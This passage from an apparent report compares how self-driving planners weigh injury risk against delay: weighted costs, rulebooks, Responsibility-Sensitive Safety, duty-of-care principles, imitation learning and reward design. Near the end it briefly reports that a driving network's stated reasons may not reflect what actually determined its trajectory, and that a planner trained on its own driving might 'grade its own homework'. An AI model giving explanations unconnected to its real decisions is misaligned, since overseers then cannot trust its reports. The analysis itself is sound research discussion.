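The simulations also left the responsibility term untested, because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. TUM (2023), the university's press office, announced plans to test the software on a research vehicle called EDGAR, but the dissertation's results come entirely from simulation. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) builds the three main terms into the training of a learned planner.

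### Risk from the other driver's seat

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) objects that existing planners, including the one from Munich, estimate risk only from the car's own perspective. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The planner's calculation includes exactly what the car is about to do, so it may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver does not know what is coming and may brake or swerve in surprise. A planner could therefore distribute risk fairly by its own figures and still leave other people in more danger than it had calculated.

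They argue that the risk to two road users can differ both in how severe a collision would be for each and in how uncertain each is about what the other will do. The criticism about severity seems unfair to Geisslinger and colleagues, whose harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different values. The criticism about uncertainty is stronger, because the Munich planner calculates collision probabilities from its own predictions of other people's movements and ignores how well those people can predict the car's.

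To test the idea, Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that could minimise any of three costs. The egoistic cost covers the risk to the car as the car sees it. The altruistic cost covers the risk to each of the others as they would see it, including their uncertainty about the car's next move. The collective cost is the average of the two:

J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The researchers ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, made up of 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recordings from a US highway. Models of what other drivers expect are still rudimentary, so they set the uncertainty about those expectations by hand to low, moderate or high.

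Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner exposed its own car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result, because it put its own car in much more danger for little extra benefit to anyone else.

Other drivers' uncertainty about what the car would do also changed how the collective planner drove. In one merge, when they could predict the car well, it accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles. When they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second. This is much like what a considerate human driver does, but a planner that used only distances and speeds would not account for the other drivers' uncertainty.

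The experiment supports the general point better than the specific criticism. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared their collective planner with egoistic and altruistic versions of itself, but did not test the Munich planner, which already counts other people's risk. They also measured success by the same estimated risks the planner minimised, and did not report injuries in simulated crashes. The collective cost gives equal weight to every risk it includes, so it is essentially the total-risk principle with better information. It still requires a choice of weights, because the planner has to balance risk against staying on its path and keeping to its target speed.

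Tolksdorf and colleagues also summarise an earlier objection by Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), who argue in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the Munich planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Conflict between principles is not in itself a fault, because the weights are there to settle it. The complaint about context is harder to answer. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Geisslinger and colleagues cite for maximin, used it to choose the basic institutions of a society when people do not know what place they will have in it. That is very different from choosing between trajectories whose probabilities the planner has just calculated.

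### Errors in the estimates

Even with well-chosen weights, an error of less than one injury per million manoeuvres in a risk estimate can make the planner choose wrongly. When a is 0.1, the weighted total is 2.2 for waiting, 1.5 for the wide pass and 2.1 for the close pass, so the planner chooses the wide pass, which has the lowest total. If the wide pass really caused 2.0 injuries per million manoeuvres instead of 1.3, its total would be 2.2, and the close pass would have been the better choice.

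Present estimates are much rougher than that. The Munich planner accounts for uncertainty about where others will go, but not for mistakes in detecting or locating them. Its predictions can spread beyond the drivable road, which leaves too little probability on the road itself and makes the planner underestimate the chance of a collision. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that the same prediction network often produced physically impossible movements and was overconfident in the first moments, so they replaced its predictions with a simpler model.

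The harm formula also has gaps. A car cannot tell how many people are in another vehicle or where they are sitting. In Geisslinger's simulations, estimated risk was lowest for the self-driving car, yet it suffered 62% of the harm under the ethical planner, largely because it could also hit fixed objects and the edge of the road.

Weights that do well in one set of scenarios may also suit only that set. CommonRoad's invented scenarios are much more dangerous than ordinary traffic, and the other vehicles in them never react, so one may hit the self-driving car from behind when it slows down. This probably explains why lowering the maximum acceptable risk from one in 100,000 to one in a million raised the total harm from 12.00 to 12.73. On a real road, the driver behind would usually brake, so weights or limits chosen for their results in these scenarios could make a car slow down less often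 than it should.

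## Trade-offs written as priorities and limits

In a weighted cost function, a long enough delay can outweigh any risk of injury. Developers who reject that can instead rank their goals in order of priority or set a limit on risk. Neither method requires deciding how many seconds of delay are equivalent to an injury, but somebody still has to choose the order or the limit.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. They define a rule as any function that gives an outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

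Each rule has a score for violations because a car sometimes has to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. If any speeding above a limit of 45 kilometres an hour scored 1, a car that had to speed for a moment could not lower its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues therefore score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting somebody still brakes.

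A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a pre-order, which is an ordering that can put one rule above another, put two rules level or leave a pair unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y under this condition:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

So x may break some rules more than y does, but only if x does better on a more important rule each time.

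Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: runs up to the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: crosses the boundary | No | Yes | No |
| d: crosses it on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

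Their first rulebook ranks "avoid being blocked" highest and "take a short path" lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Under these rules, trajectory a is the worst and c is better than d, but b is not ranked against c or d. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage because people writing a rulebook can leave out priorities they don't need to settle. The planner still has to pick one trajectory, so developers add priorities until the order is complete. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance outranks lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. The researchers tried both orders with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planned path stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary when clearance did. Passing a cyclist involves much the same choice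 between passing close and passing wide.

Local law and custom can change the order. Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook of rules that hold everywhere, which each country or state then refines. New rules have to enter at the bottom, because a rule added higher up could overturn priorities that people had already settled. The car could also learn figures such as clearance by observing local driving. The researchers think this is safe as long as the safety rules stay on top. That depends on what the safety rules require, because in a town where most drivers pass cyclists closely, the car would learn a small clearance, and a close pass would comply with it. Priorities may also need to change between situations in the same town. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios, makes this manageable by moving whole groups of similar rules up or down.

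NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They thought human safety should come first, but regarded all other priorities as open to discussion and thought engineers should not choose the important ones.

Developers can also put weights in a rulebook by merging two rules of equal rank into one weighted sum. Censi and colleagues did this for a lane change near a junction, where they combined lateness and sharpness of turning. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. Both describe a weighted cost function as a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank. A strict order is the opposite case, in which every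 rule ranks above or below every other.

### Finding the best trajectory

N rules can be kept or broken in 2^N combinations, which is 64 for six rules and 32,768 for fifteen. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that first looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule. If there is none, the software relaxes the lowest-ranking rules and tries again, working upwards until it finds a trajectory. The method assumes that everyone else's movements are known in advance. A longer version, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), adds a planner that uses only what the car can sense at the time.

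In one of the researchers' scenarios, a pedestrian has just got out of a parked car that partly blocks the lane. No trajectory satisfies all eight rules, so the software relaxes the lowest-priority rule, the minimum speed. The car then stops behind the parked car, and by the researchers' definition no trajectory is better. But they remark that stopping "might not be a desirable behavior", relax lane keeping and comfort as well, and get a trajectory that goes around the parked car. This second trajectory ranks below the first in their order, although it is probably what a sensible driver would do. The researchers were therefore overruling their rulebook case by case, which a planner cannot do by itself.

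Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid the long search by turning the order back into a sum:

R = Σ (a^(N−i+1) · sᵢ + ρᵢ / N)

Rule 1 is the most important. The term sᵢ is 1 if the trajectory keeps rule i and 0 if it breaks it, and ρᵢ measures by how much it keeps or breaks the rule. As long as a is greater than 2 and each ρᵢ lies between −a/2 and a/2, keeping a rule is always worth more than all the lower rules combined can contribute. With six rules and the researchers' value of 2.01 for a, keeping the top rule earns 65.9 points, compared with 63.3 for keeping all five others. The planner looks for the trajectory with the highest R, which took at most a tenth of a second in simulated road scenarios.

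Steep weights can reproduce a strict order here because each rule counts mainly as kept or broken. A trajectory that crosses a line by a centimetre loses the same large number of points as one that crosses by a metre, and only the small ρ term distinguishes them. The planner replaces the sudden step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve so that standard optimisation methods work, which makes the order only approximate very close to the threshold.

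The six rules, from highest to lowest priority, were to avoid collisions, not to cross a solid line, not to cross a dashed line, to line up with the lane, to drive at 2 metres a second or more, and to stay below 15 metres a second. Veer and colleagues tested them with a stationary car ahead. When their car was too fast to stop, it crossed the dashed line into a gap in the next lane. When another vehicle filled that gap, it crossed the solid line onto the shoulder. When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped, because the rules against crossing either line rank above the minimum speed. The same six rules produced three sensible responses without retuning, but they would also keep the car stopped after the next lane had emptied.

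Researchers are still developing faster planners of this type, for example in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). A faster planner will still keep a car stopped if the rules rank stopping above driving on.

### Strict order compared with weights

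The same thing can happen behind the cyclist. Suppose no trajectory may expose any one person to more than 0.6 injuries per million manoeuvres. The close pass gives the cyclist a risk of 2.0, so the planner rejects it. Waiting and passing wide both comply, with highest individual risks of 0.1 and 0.5. The car then waits if keeping off the centre line outranks progress, and passes wide if progress ranks higher.

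The table compares both orders with a weighted cost function that has no limit and counts each second of delay as 0.05 injuries per million manoeuvres (a = 0.05). The risks are the same in every row, and only the wait and the room to pass change.

| Situation | Limit, centre line, progress | Limit, progress, centre line | Weights only, a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 3 seconds | Waits | Passes wide | Waits |
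| Wait of 20 seconds | Waits | Passes wide | Waits |
| Wait of 10 minutes | Waits | Passes wide | Passes wide |
| Wait of 10 minutes, no room to pass wide | Waits | Waits | Passes close |

If staying within the centre line ranks above progress, no delay can justify crossing it. The car would follow the cyclist for ten minutes, with a queue behind it, to avoid a manoeuvre that most drivers would consider normal. With the order reversed, the car would cross the line for even a trivial gain. A wide pass takes 2 seconds, so the car would add 1.1 injuries per million manoeuvres to save one second.

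The weighted planner chooses correctly in the first three rows. For the ten-minute wait, waiting totals 30.2 and the wide pass only 1.4. But if oncoming traffic leaves no room for a wide pass, the planner squeezes past the cyclist, because the close pass totals only 2.1. With these weights, it would do so for any wait longer than 38 seconds. It makes this choice only because other people have waited longer, although the risk to the cyclist is as high as before.

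A planner can combine the two methods by applying the limit first and then using the weights to choose among the remaining options. It would then wait in rows one, two and four and pass wide in row three. Geisslinger's planner works this way, with a maximum acceptable risk as its limit. Developers who prefer a strict order could get the same result by adding a rule against delays of more than a minute and ranking it above the centre-line rule. The car would then wait 59 seconds but not 61, so the one-minute threshold acts as an exchange rate, except that the trade-off changes suddenly instead of gradually.

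The limit has its own faults. It would allow a trajectory that exposed three people to 0.59 each, 1.77 in total, but reject one that exposed a single person to 0.61. On the faster road imagined earlier, the wide pass exposes people in both cars to 1.5, so the limit rules out every way of passing, and the car waits for as long as the cyclist is there. A strict order with injuries at the top and no limit would be worse. Waiting always has a slightly lower risk than passing, so the planner would never reach the rules below.

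These calculations all assume that the planner can predict the full length of the wait. A planner that plans only ten seconds ahead counts at most ten seconds of delay, so its total penalty for waiting is at most 0.7. Even with weights, it would wait in every round unless developers made the penalty grow with the time already lost.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Limits can be set as distances instead of levels of risk, which a car can only estimate roughly. Mobileye, a maker of self-driving technology, uses distances in its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the model, which was meant to give developers a safety case they could prove. To show by driving alone that a car causes fewer than one fatality in a billion hours, a company would need to drive about 30 billion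 miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

No car can guarantee that nobody will ever hit it, since a car boxed in on a motorway has nowhere to go. RSS aims to guarantee that the car never causes a collision. The model formalises five rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving across in front of them.
3. Do not insist on priority when somebody else fails to give way.
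4. Drive cautiously where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a collision whenever that is possible without causing a second one.

For the first rule, the minimum distance to the car in front is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The formula covers a worst case in which the front car brakes at b_front, the hardest braking that the model assumes. The rear car accelerates at a_acc throughout its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_own, the least braking that it promises. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond in this way or better. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it will then never hit the front car, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_front and does not reverse.

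In an invented example, two cars are travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, one behind the other, with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a_acc at 2 metres per second squared, b_own at 4 and b_front at 8. The rear car covers 7.2 metres while responding and 27.7 while braking, and the front car covers 12.1 metres before it stops. The minimum distance is therefore about 23 metres. The table changes one assumption at a time. It also gives the most cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

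| Assumption | Minimum distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 23 metres | 1,830 |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 | 19 metres | 2,140 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 35 metres | 1,270 |
| Own car brakes at 6 or more | 14 metres | 2,760 |
| Response takes 1 second | 34 metres | 1,290 |

The formula has no term for traffic flow, but whoever chooses b_front has to consider it. Lowering b_front from 8 to 6 lets 310 more cars through each hour, but leaves the rear car up to 4 metres short if the car in front brakes at 8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no finite value covers every possible case, and point out that an infinite value would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. Whoever chooses a finite value must decide how rare harder braking has to be before it can be left out, and that decision trades collisions against time, as a weight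 does.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says these assumptions set the "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". In Berk's *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz says the trade-off between safety and speed is what affects 99% of the moral questions about self-driving cars. He says Mobileye can tune its system to match local drivers, but regulators should first decide whether they like how people drive there.

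RSS still has an advantage over a weighted sum. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, and anyone can calculate how a different assumption would change the following distance. A regulator would find it much harder to judge whether equality between road users should have a weight of 0.12. But one set of values will not suit all conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a following distance safe enough for an icy hill would make a car almost unusable on a dry, flat road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for rain, ice and snow, but the car then has to know what kind of surface it is on.

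RSS also has a formula for cars driving towards each other, which applies when a car passes the cyclist wide. Both cars must be able to stop before they meet, and the one on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. Suppose both travel at 50 kilometres an hour, the passing car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the oncoming car at 3, and the other values stay the same. The minimum distance is then about 79 metres. If the pass takes five seconds, the cars come 139 metres closer in that time, so the oncoming car must be at least 218 metres away at the start. Neither German law nor the Highway Code gives a figure for the distance needed to protect the oncoming driver. The formula does not determine whether a 20-second wait justifies passing, so a planner that uses RSS still needs weights or priorities to choose among the trajectories that RSS permits.

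*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model to cars that run part of their computing on remote machines.

### When another road user creates the conflict

The fifth rule of RSS does not cover cases where a car cannot avoid one collision without causing another. The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes criticises this gap in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023).

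One possibility is to rank collisions by fault. Censi and colleagues tried this in a planning experiment, which they present as capturing the idea behind RSS. A car travelling at 34 kilometres an hour suddenly detects two vehicles 12 metres ahead, one in the opposite lane and one coming towards it in its own lane. It needs about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. When collisions for which it would be at fault count as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle on the wrong side of the road at a higher speed. The difference in speed was probably small here, but a strict ranking by fault would lead to the same choice however large the difference.

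*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), written by Gerdes and engineers from Ford, argues that traffic law and court decisions already form a social contract for driving. Its core is a duty of care, which requires everyone on the road to take reasonable care not to harm others. The paper concludes that a car may never breach the duty it owes to one person to resolve a conflict with another.

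To put this into software, D'Amato and colleagues define a duty-of-care envelope, which is the smallest acceptable distance from each road user in the current conditions. When the planner predicts a collision, it looks for a trajectory in this order:

1. Avoid the collision, keep everybody outside the envelope and obey traffic law.
2. Let the person who is about to be hit come inside the envelope, but nobody else.
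3. Break a traffic rule as well, if the car can return to legal driving or reach a safe state by the end of the trajectory.
4. If the collision is unavoidable, brake and steer as hard as possible to make it less severe, still keeping everybody else outside the envelope.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If a vehicle is coming, the car brakes as hard as it can in its own lane, even if it will hit the pedestrian. The planner doesn't compare ages, numbers of people or chances of survival. This behaviour agrees with the German Ethics Commission's rule that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't create them.

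American law supports crossing the empty lane. A driver can plead necessity after breaking a traffic rule to prevent imminent harm, if there was no reasonable alternative. A Texas court has held that leaving the lane is no offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. But the necessity defence also depends on whether the harm avoided was greater than the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues reduce that comparison to whether a collision occurs, whatever its severity. This strict reading of the duty is their own, and courts do not require it.

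The principles can lead to harsh results. Suppose the pedestrian has an 80% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane. Swerving would save the pedestrian but bring an oncoming car inside the envelope, with a 1% chance of a minor collision. The principles forbid the swerve because entering the envelope is a breach even if nobody gets hurt. Many people would think this wrong, especially if the pedestrian were a small child, who can hardly have broken a social contract.

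Gerdes would reply that a car cannot know such percentages, because it cannot predict what other people will do or how badly a particular impact will hurt them. People who follow the rules also need to trust that a self-driving car will not steer at them. That need does not depend on the pedestrian being to blame, since the oncoming driver has the same claim not to be put at risk when the pedestrian is a child. Together these are good reasons not to swerve when the risks are at all similar. They are much weaker when one risk is eighty times the other and the likely harms also differ greatly, because a rough estimate would then be good enough.

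A smaller envelope would permit the swerve in more cases. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an envelope based on extreme assumptions about other people can take away a car's means of escape. They therefore consider the RSS following distance, which is considerably longer than the law requires, too cautious to serve as the envelope. So the size of the envelope determines how much risk the car may impose on a bystander to save someone else, even though the principles appear to rule out any such trade.

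The principles also set no priority between two people who step out at once from opposite sides, because both are then part of the original conflict. D'Amato and colleagues expect such situations to be extremely rare. They do not promise the best outcome in every case, but they want cars to behave consistently and in a legally defensible way in these situations.

Under this approach, when no collision is imminent, the car must obey every explicit traffic rule, even those that most human drivers routinely break. Where the law leaves room for judgement, as with "when safe to do so", the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving if the risk is not unreasonable. It could therefore cross a broken line to give the cyclist plenty of room when passing, once developers had decided how much risk to the oncoming driver is reasonable. If the line were solid and the law made no exception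 for passing cyclists, the car would wait, for ten minutes if necessary. D'Amato and colleagues accept that this reduces mobility, and advise developers who think a traffic rule is pointless to ask the regulator to change it.

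## Trade-offs learned from data and rewards

Many newer cars have no written rule for how much risk justifies crossing the centre line. Instead, a neural network turns sensor data into the car's next movements. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that training adjusts. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, defends this approach in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) by arguing that "codifying human values is really difficult".

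Elluswamy's main example in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) is a "tiny trolley problem" in which a Tesla comes to a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through the water or go round it in the oncoming lane. A rule against driving through puddles would conflict with a rule against entering the oncoming lane, and the right choice depends on how far ahead the car can see.

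Developers could write rules for this puddle. Mobileye's formula already gives the clear distance a car needs before using the oncoming lane, and a cost function could include a penalty for driving through water. The stronger argument for learning is that there will always be more cases like this one. One Tesla waited for the last of several chickens to cross a road, while another backed away from some geese that were standing still and drove round them. A car can tell the two situations apart partly by how the birds move their legs, but developers are unlikely to write a detector for that movement.

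The network still has to weigh driving through a puddle against spending a few seconds in the wrong lane. Training determines how it does this, and developers influence the result by choosing which drivers it copies, what rewards it receives and what checks are placed on it.

### Copying drivers

In imitation learning, developers give a network recordings of traffic and of what the driver did next. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the driver's actions. The training objective has no term for injury or delay, so the network learns the trade-off between them from the recorded drivers.

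The trade-off a network learns from recorded drivers also depends on how developers measure its closeness to them. Suppose that 60 of 100 drivers stayed directly behind a cyclist and 40 passed wide, two metres to the side. A network that minimises the average squared error will aim for the mean, 0.8 metres to the side at a speed between the two, which is a close pass that none of the drivers chose. A network that proposes several trajectories and gives each a probability avoids this mistake. But if the car always takes the most likely trajectory, it will stay behind the cyclist every time, although only 60% of the drivers did. If those 60 drivers had passed close instead, every car in the fleet would pass close.

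Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval of its supervised driving system, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Someone has to decide what counts as high quality. A standard based on smooth, brisk progress will favour different drivers from one based on how much room they leave for cyclists. Elluswamy estimates that customers' cars could supply about 500 years of driving a day, most of it uneventful, so Tesla also has to decide which situations are interesting enough to collect.

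Copying human drivers can lead a car to exceed the speed limit. Tesla asked European regulators to let the system exceed the detected limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. In 708 randomly chosen samples of driving above the detected limit, the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it in 98% of the high-speed cases. This is good evidence that the car fits in with other traffic, but it does not show that the traffic was moving at a safe speed. D'Amato and colleagues would have the car keep to the limit.

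According to Teslarati, Elluswamy has written that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value", but the data records what people do, which can differ from what they value. Few of the drivers in Portland who failed to stop for Black pedestrians would have defended treating them differently. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, warns that large collections of data carry unspoken norms of this kind, which are hard to identify and even harder to change. Drivers also get little feedback about the risk they impose on cyclists, so a network that copies them may learn their poor sense of a safe gap along with their skill in handling a car.

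### Rewards and the crashes they accept

Reinforcement learning does not need a driver to copy. The network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to a high total reward. In a common form, the total is

G = R₀ + γ·R₁ + γ²·R₂ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, a penalty for a collision ten seconds away counts for only 37% of its full value. A number that developers may choose to make training stable therefore also affects how much the car gives up now to avoid danger later.

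Roff argues that the important moral choices lie in a system's objectives and its value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation. When objectives such as comfort and saving energy conflict, engineers must rank them or specify how to trade one for the other. Roff adds that a car could not learn the right answer to a trolley case unless somebody had first decided it. However, developers shape the value function only indirectly, by choosing the rewards and discount factor from which the network learns it.

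In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tested whether researchers had chosen sensible reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications, and for nine they could calculate the total reward for a car that crashed halfway through its trip and for one that stayed parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

The researchers then calculated how many crashes each reward function would accept before it favoured staying parked. At the point of indifference,

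G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where p is the share of trips that succeed. As an invented example, suppose that arriving earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing costs 900. Then p is 0.9, so this reward function favours driving as long as at least nine trips succeed for every crash. With trips of 10 kilometres, and crashes halfway, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points.

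Knox and colleagues compared the nine published reward functions with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. Even the strictest would have favoured putting a car on the road that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which the researchers say nobody should judge by road safety standards.

A low crash penalty is useful early in training, when a network crashes constantly and a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. All eight teams that described their methods had instead adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. That can hide a bad trade-off until the car meets a situation the team did not test.

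Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A reward for staying near the centre of the lane would discourage a car from leaving plenty of room when it passes the cyclist, even on a straight, empty road.

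A trained car can crash less often than its reward function would accept, because even a small crash penalty will teach it to brake when braking barely reduces its reward. A penalty that is too small matters when driving safely takes longer, because the car then gives up too little time to avoid a crash. The nine reward functions also came from research projects, so the results are a warning about how easily experts get rewards wrong, but they provide little evidence about the rewards that Waymo or Tesla uses.

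### Training under a risk limit

A reward function can leave risk out altogether if developers limit it separately. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a planner to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its estimated risk below a limit. They took the risk formulas from Geisslinger and colleagues, including the terms for total risk, equality and the greatest harm. In simplified form, the planner maximises

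reward − λ·(risk − limit)

Training raises λ, the weight on risk, when the risk is above the limit and lowers λ, though never below zero, when the risk is under the limit. Developers choose only the limit, and training finds the weight needed to meet it.

The network outputs a sideways position, a speed and a planning time of up to two seconds, and conventional software turns these into a smooth trajectory. Dangerous moments were rare in the data, so Li and Okhrin trained the network more often on the experiences it had predicted least accurately, including the risky ones. They trained it in a simulator on 1,300 scenes recorded in real traffic and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average estimated risk, with the strictest limit they tried in cases where a limit applied.

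| Version | Risk to its own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Everyone's risk as a penalty in the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Everyone's risk under a limit, ordinary choice of experiences | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Only its own risk under a limit, full method | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk under a limit, full method | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The full method cut the risk to others by 82%. The limit alone did no better than a penalty in the reward, and the large improvement came only when the network also trained more on the experiences it had predicted badly. Considering everyone's risk instead of only the car's own made a smaller difference, which was modest compared with the variation in the results.

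One test scene closely resembles the running example, with a cyclist ahead on a two-lane road and dense traffic coming the other way. The version without a risk term squeezed past the cyclist, while the version trained with the full method on everyone's risk stayed behind.

The rewards help explain the first result. The car earned 25 points for arriving, lost 10 for hitting a vehicle, and lost 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If we apply the test from Knox and colleagues to these figures alone, leaving out the smaller step-by-step rewards for speed and progress, driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car hits a cyclist about once every 1.1 trip lengths. In the full method, the risk limit has to provide nearly all the caution that the rewards lack.

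Li and Okhrin measured success mainly with the same kind of risk estimate that they had used in training. They estimated the risk to cyclists and pedestrians from those people's recorded paths, with some random error added, but a car on the road could not know these paths in advance. Their strictest limit was 0.6 on a scale of accumulated risk. This limit is easier to enforce in training than a set of weights, but a regulator would struggle to say how many injuries it permits.

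### What developers put around the network

Waymo uses both imitation and rewards to train its planner. It once relied heavily on recordings of good human drivers, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than those recordings. A trained model called the Critic identifies poor driving in the driverless cars' records, based on safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Waymo then generates better alternatives and trains the planner on them. The Critic also helps supply the rewards and penalties in simulation. As the planner learns less from people and more from corrected versions of its own driving, the Critic's standards increasingly determine how it makes trade-offs.

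Waymo says that without a robust Critic, the planner would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains, because the planner, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model and could share a blind spot. The separate layer that checks each trajectory is also partly a product of machine learning.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai said that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best AI models still make things up. Tesla, the best-known of those competitors, uses a network that turns camera images and other inputs directly into steering and acceleration. By June 2026, when Elluswamy gave a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla was also using this approach in its robotaxis in three Texas cities,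 with no one supervising from inside the car.

| Developer | What proposes the driving | Other safeguards the developer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A trained model with three main parts | A separate, AI-based layer that enforces physical and legal limits |
| Tesla | One trained network | A copy of the network on a second chip, for cross-checking and hardware failures |
| Wayve | One trained model | A "safety expert sub-system" |
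| Nvidia | One trained driving system | A parallel safety system of the classical kind |

Tesla's second chip can keep the car going if the first one fails, but it runs a copy of the same network, so it will probably make the same bad trade-offs. NVIDIA says its classical system provides guardrails for the trained one. Wayve, a British company that supplies carmakers, has explained less, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* could find no details of how Wayve's safety subsystem works. The article also argues that companies exaggerate their differences. Waymo, like Tesla and Wayve, trains its main model end to end, meaning that an error in the final driving decision leads to adjustments throughout the model. Waymo still divides the model into three parts so that engineers can test each one separately.

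Checks resolve only some of the conflicts. When the car is behind the cyclist, they could rule out a close pass or a wide pass at the wrong time, but the network would still decide whether a 20-second wait justified crossing the centre line.

Some systems also reason in language. Waymo uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals or a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. The model is too slow to steer the car and judges space too poorly, so it only gives the planner hints. Nvidia has released a research model called Alpamayo 1. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, it reasons from video and shows its logic.

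A written reason, such as "waiting because the cyclist is wobbling", would make a trade-off much easier to discuss. But the network produces both the reason and the trajectory, and a plausible reason may not be what determined the trajectory. Elluswamy says Tesla can train its network with such reasoning and skip it while driving to save time. Engineers can still ask for an explanation afterwards. If it is wrong, it may reveal what the network misunderstood, though a correct explanation is weaker evidence that the network will choose well next time.

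### The same experience in every car

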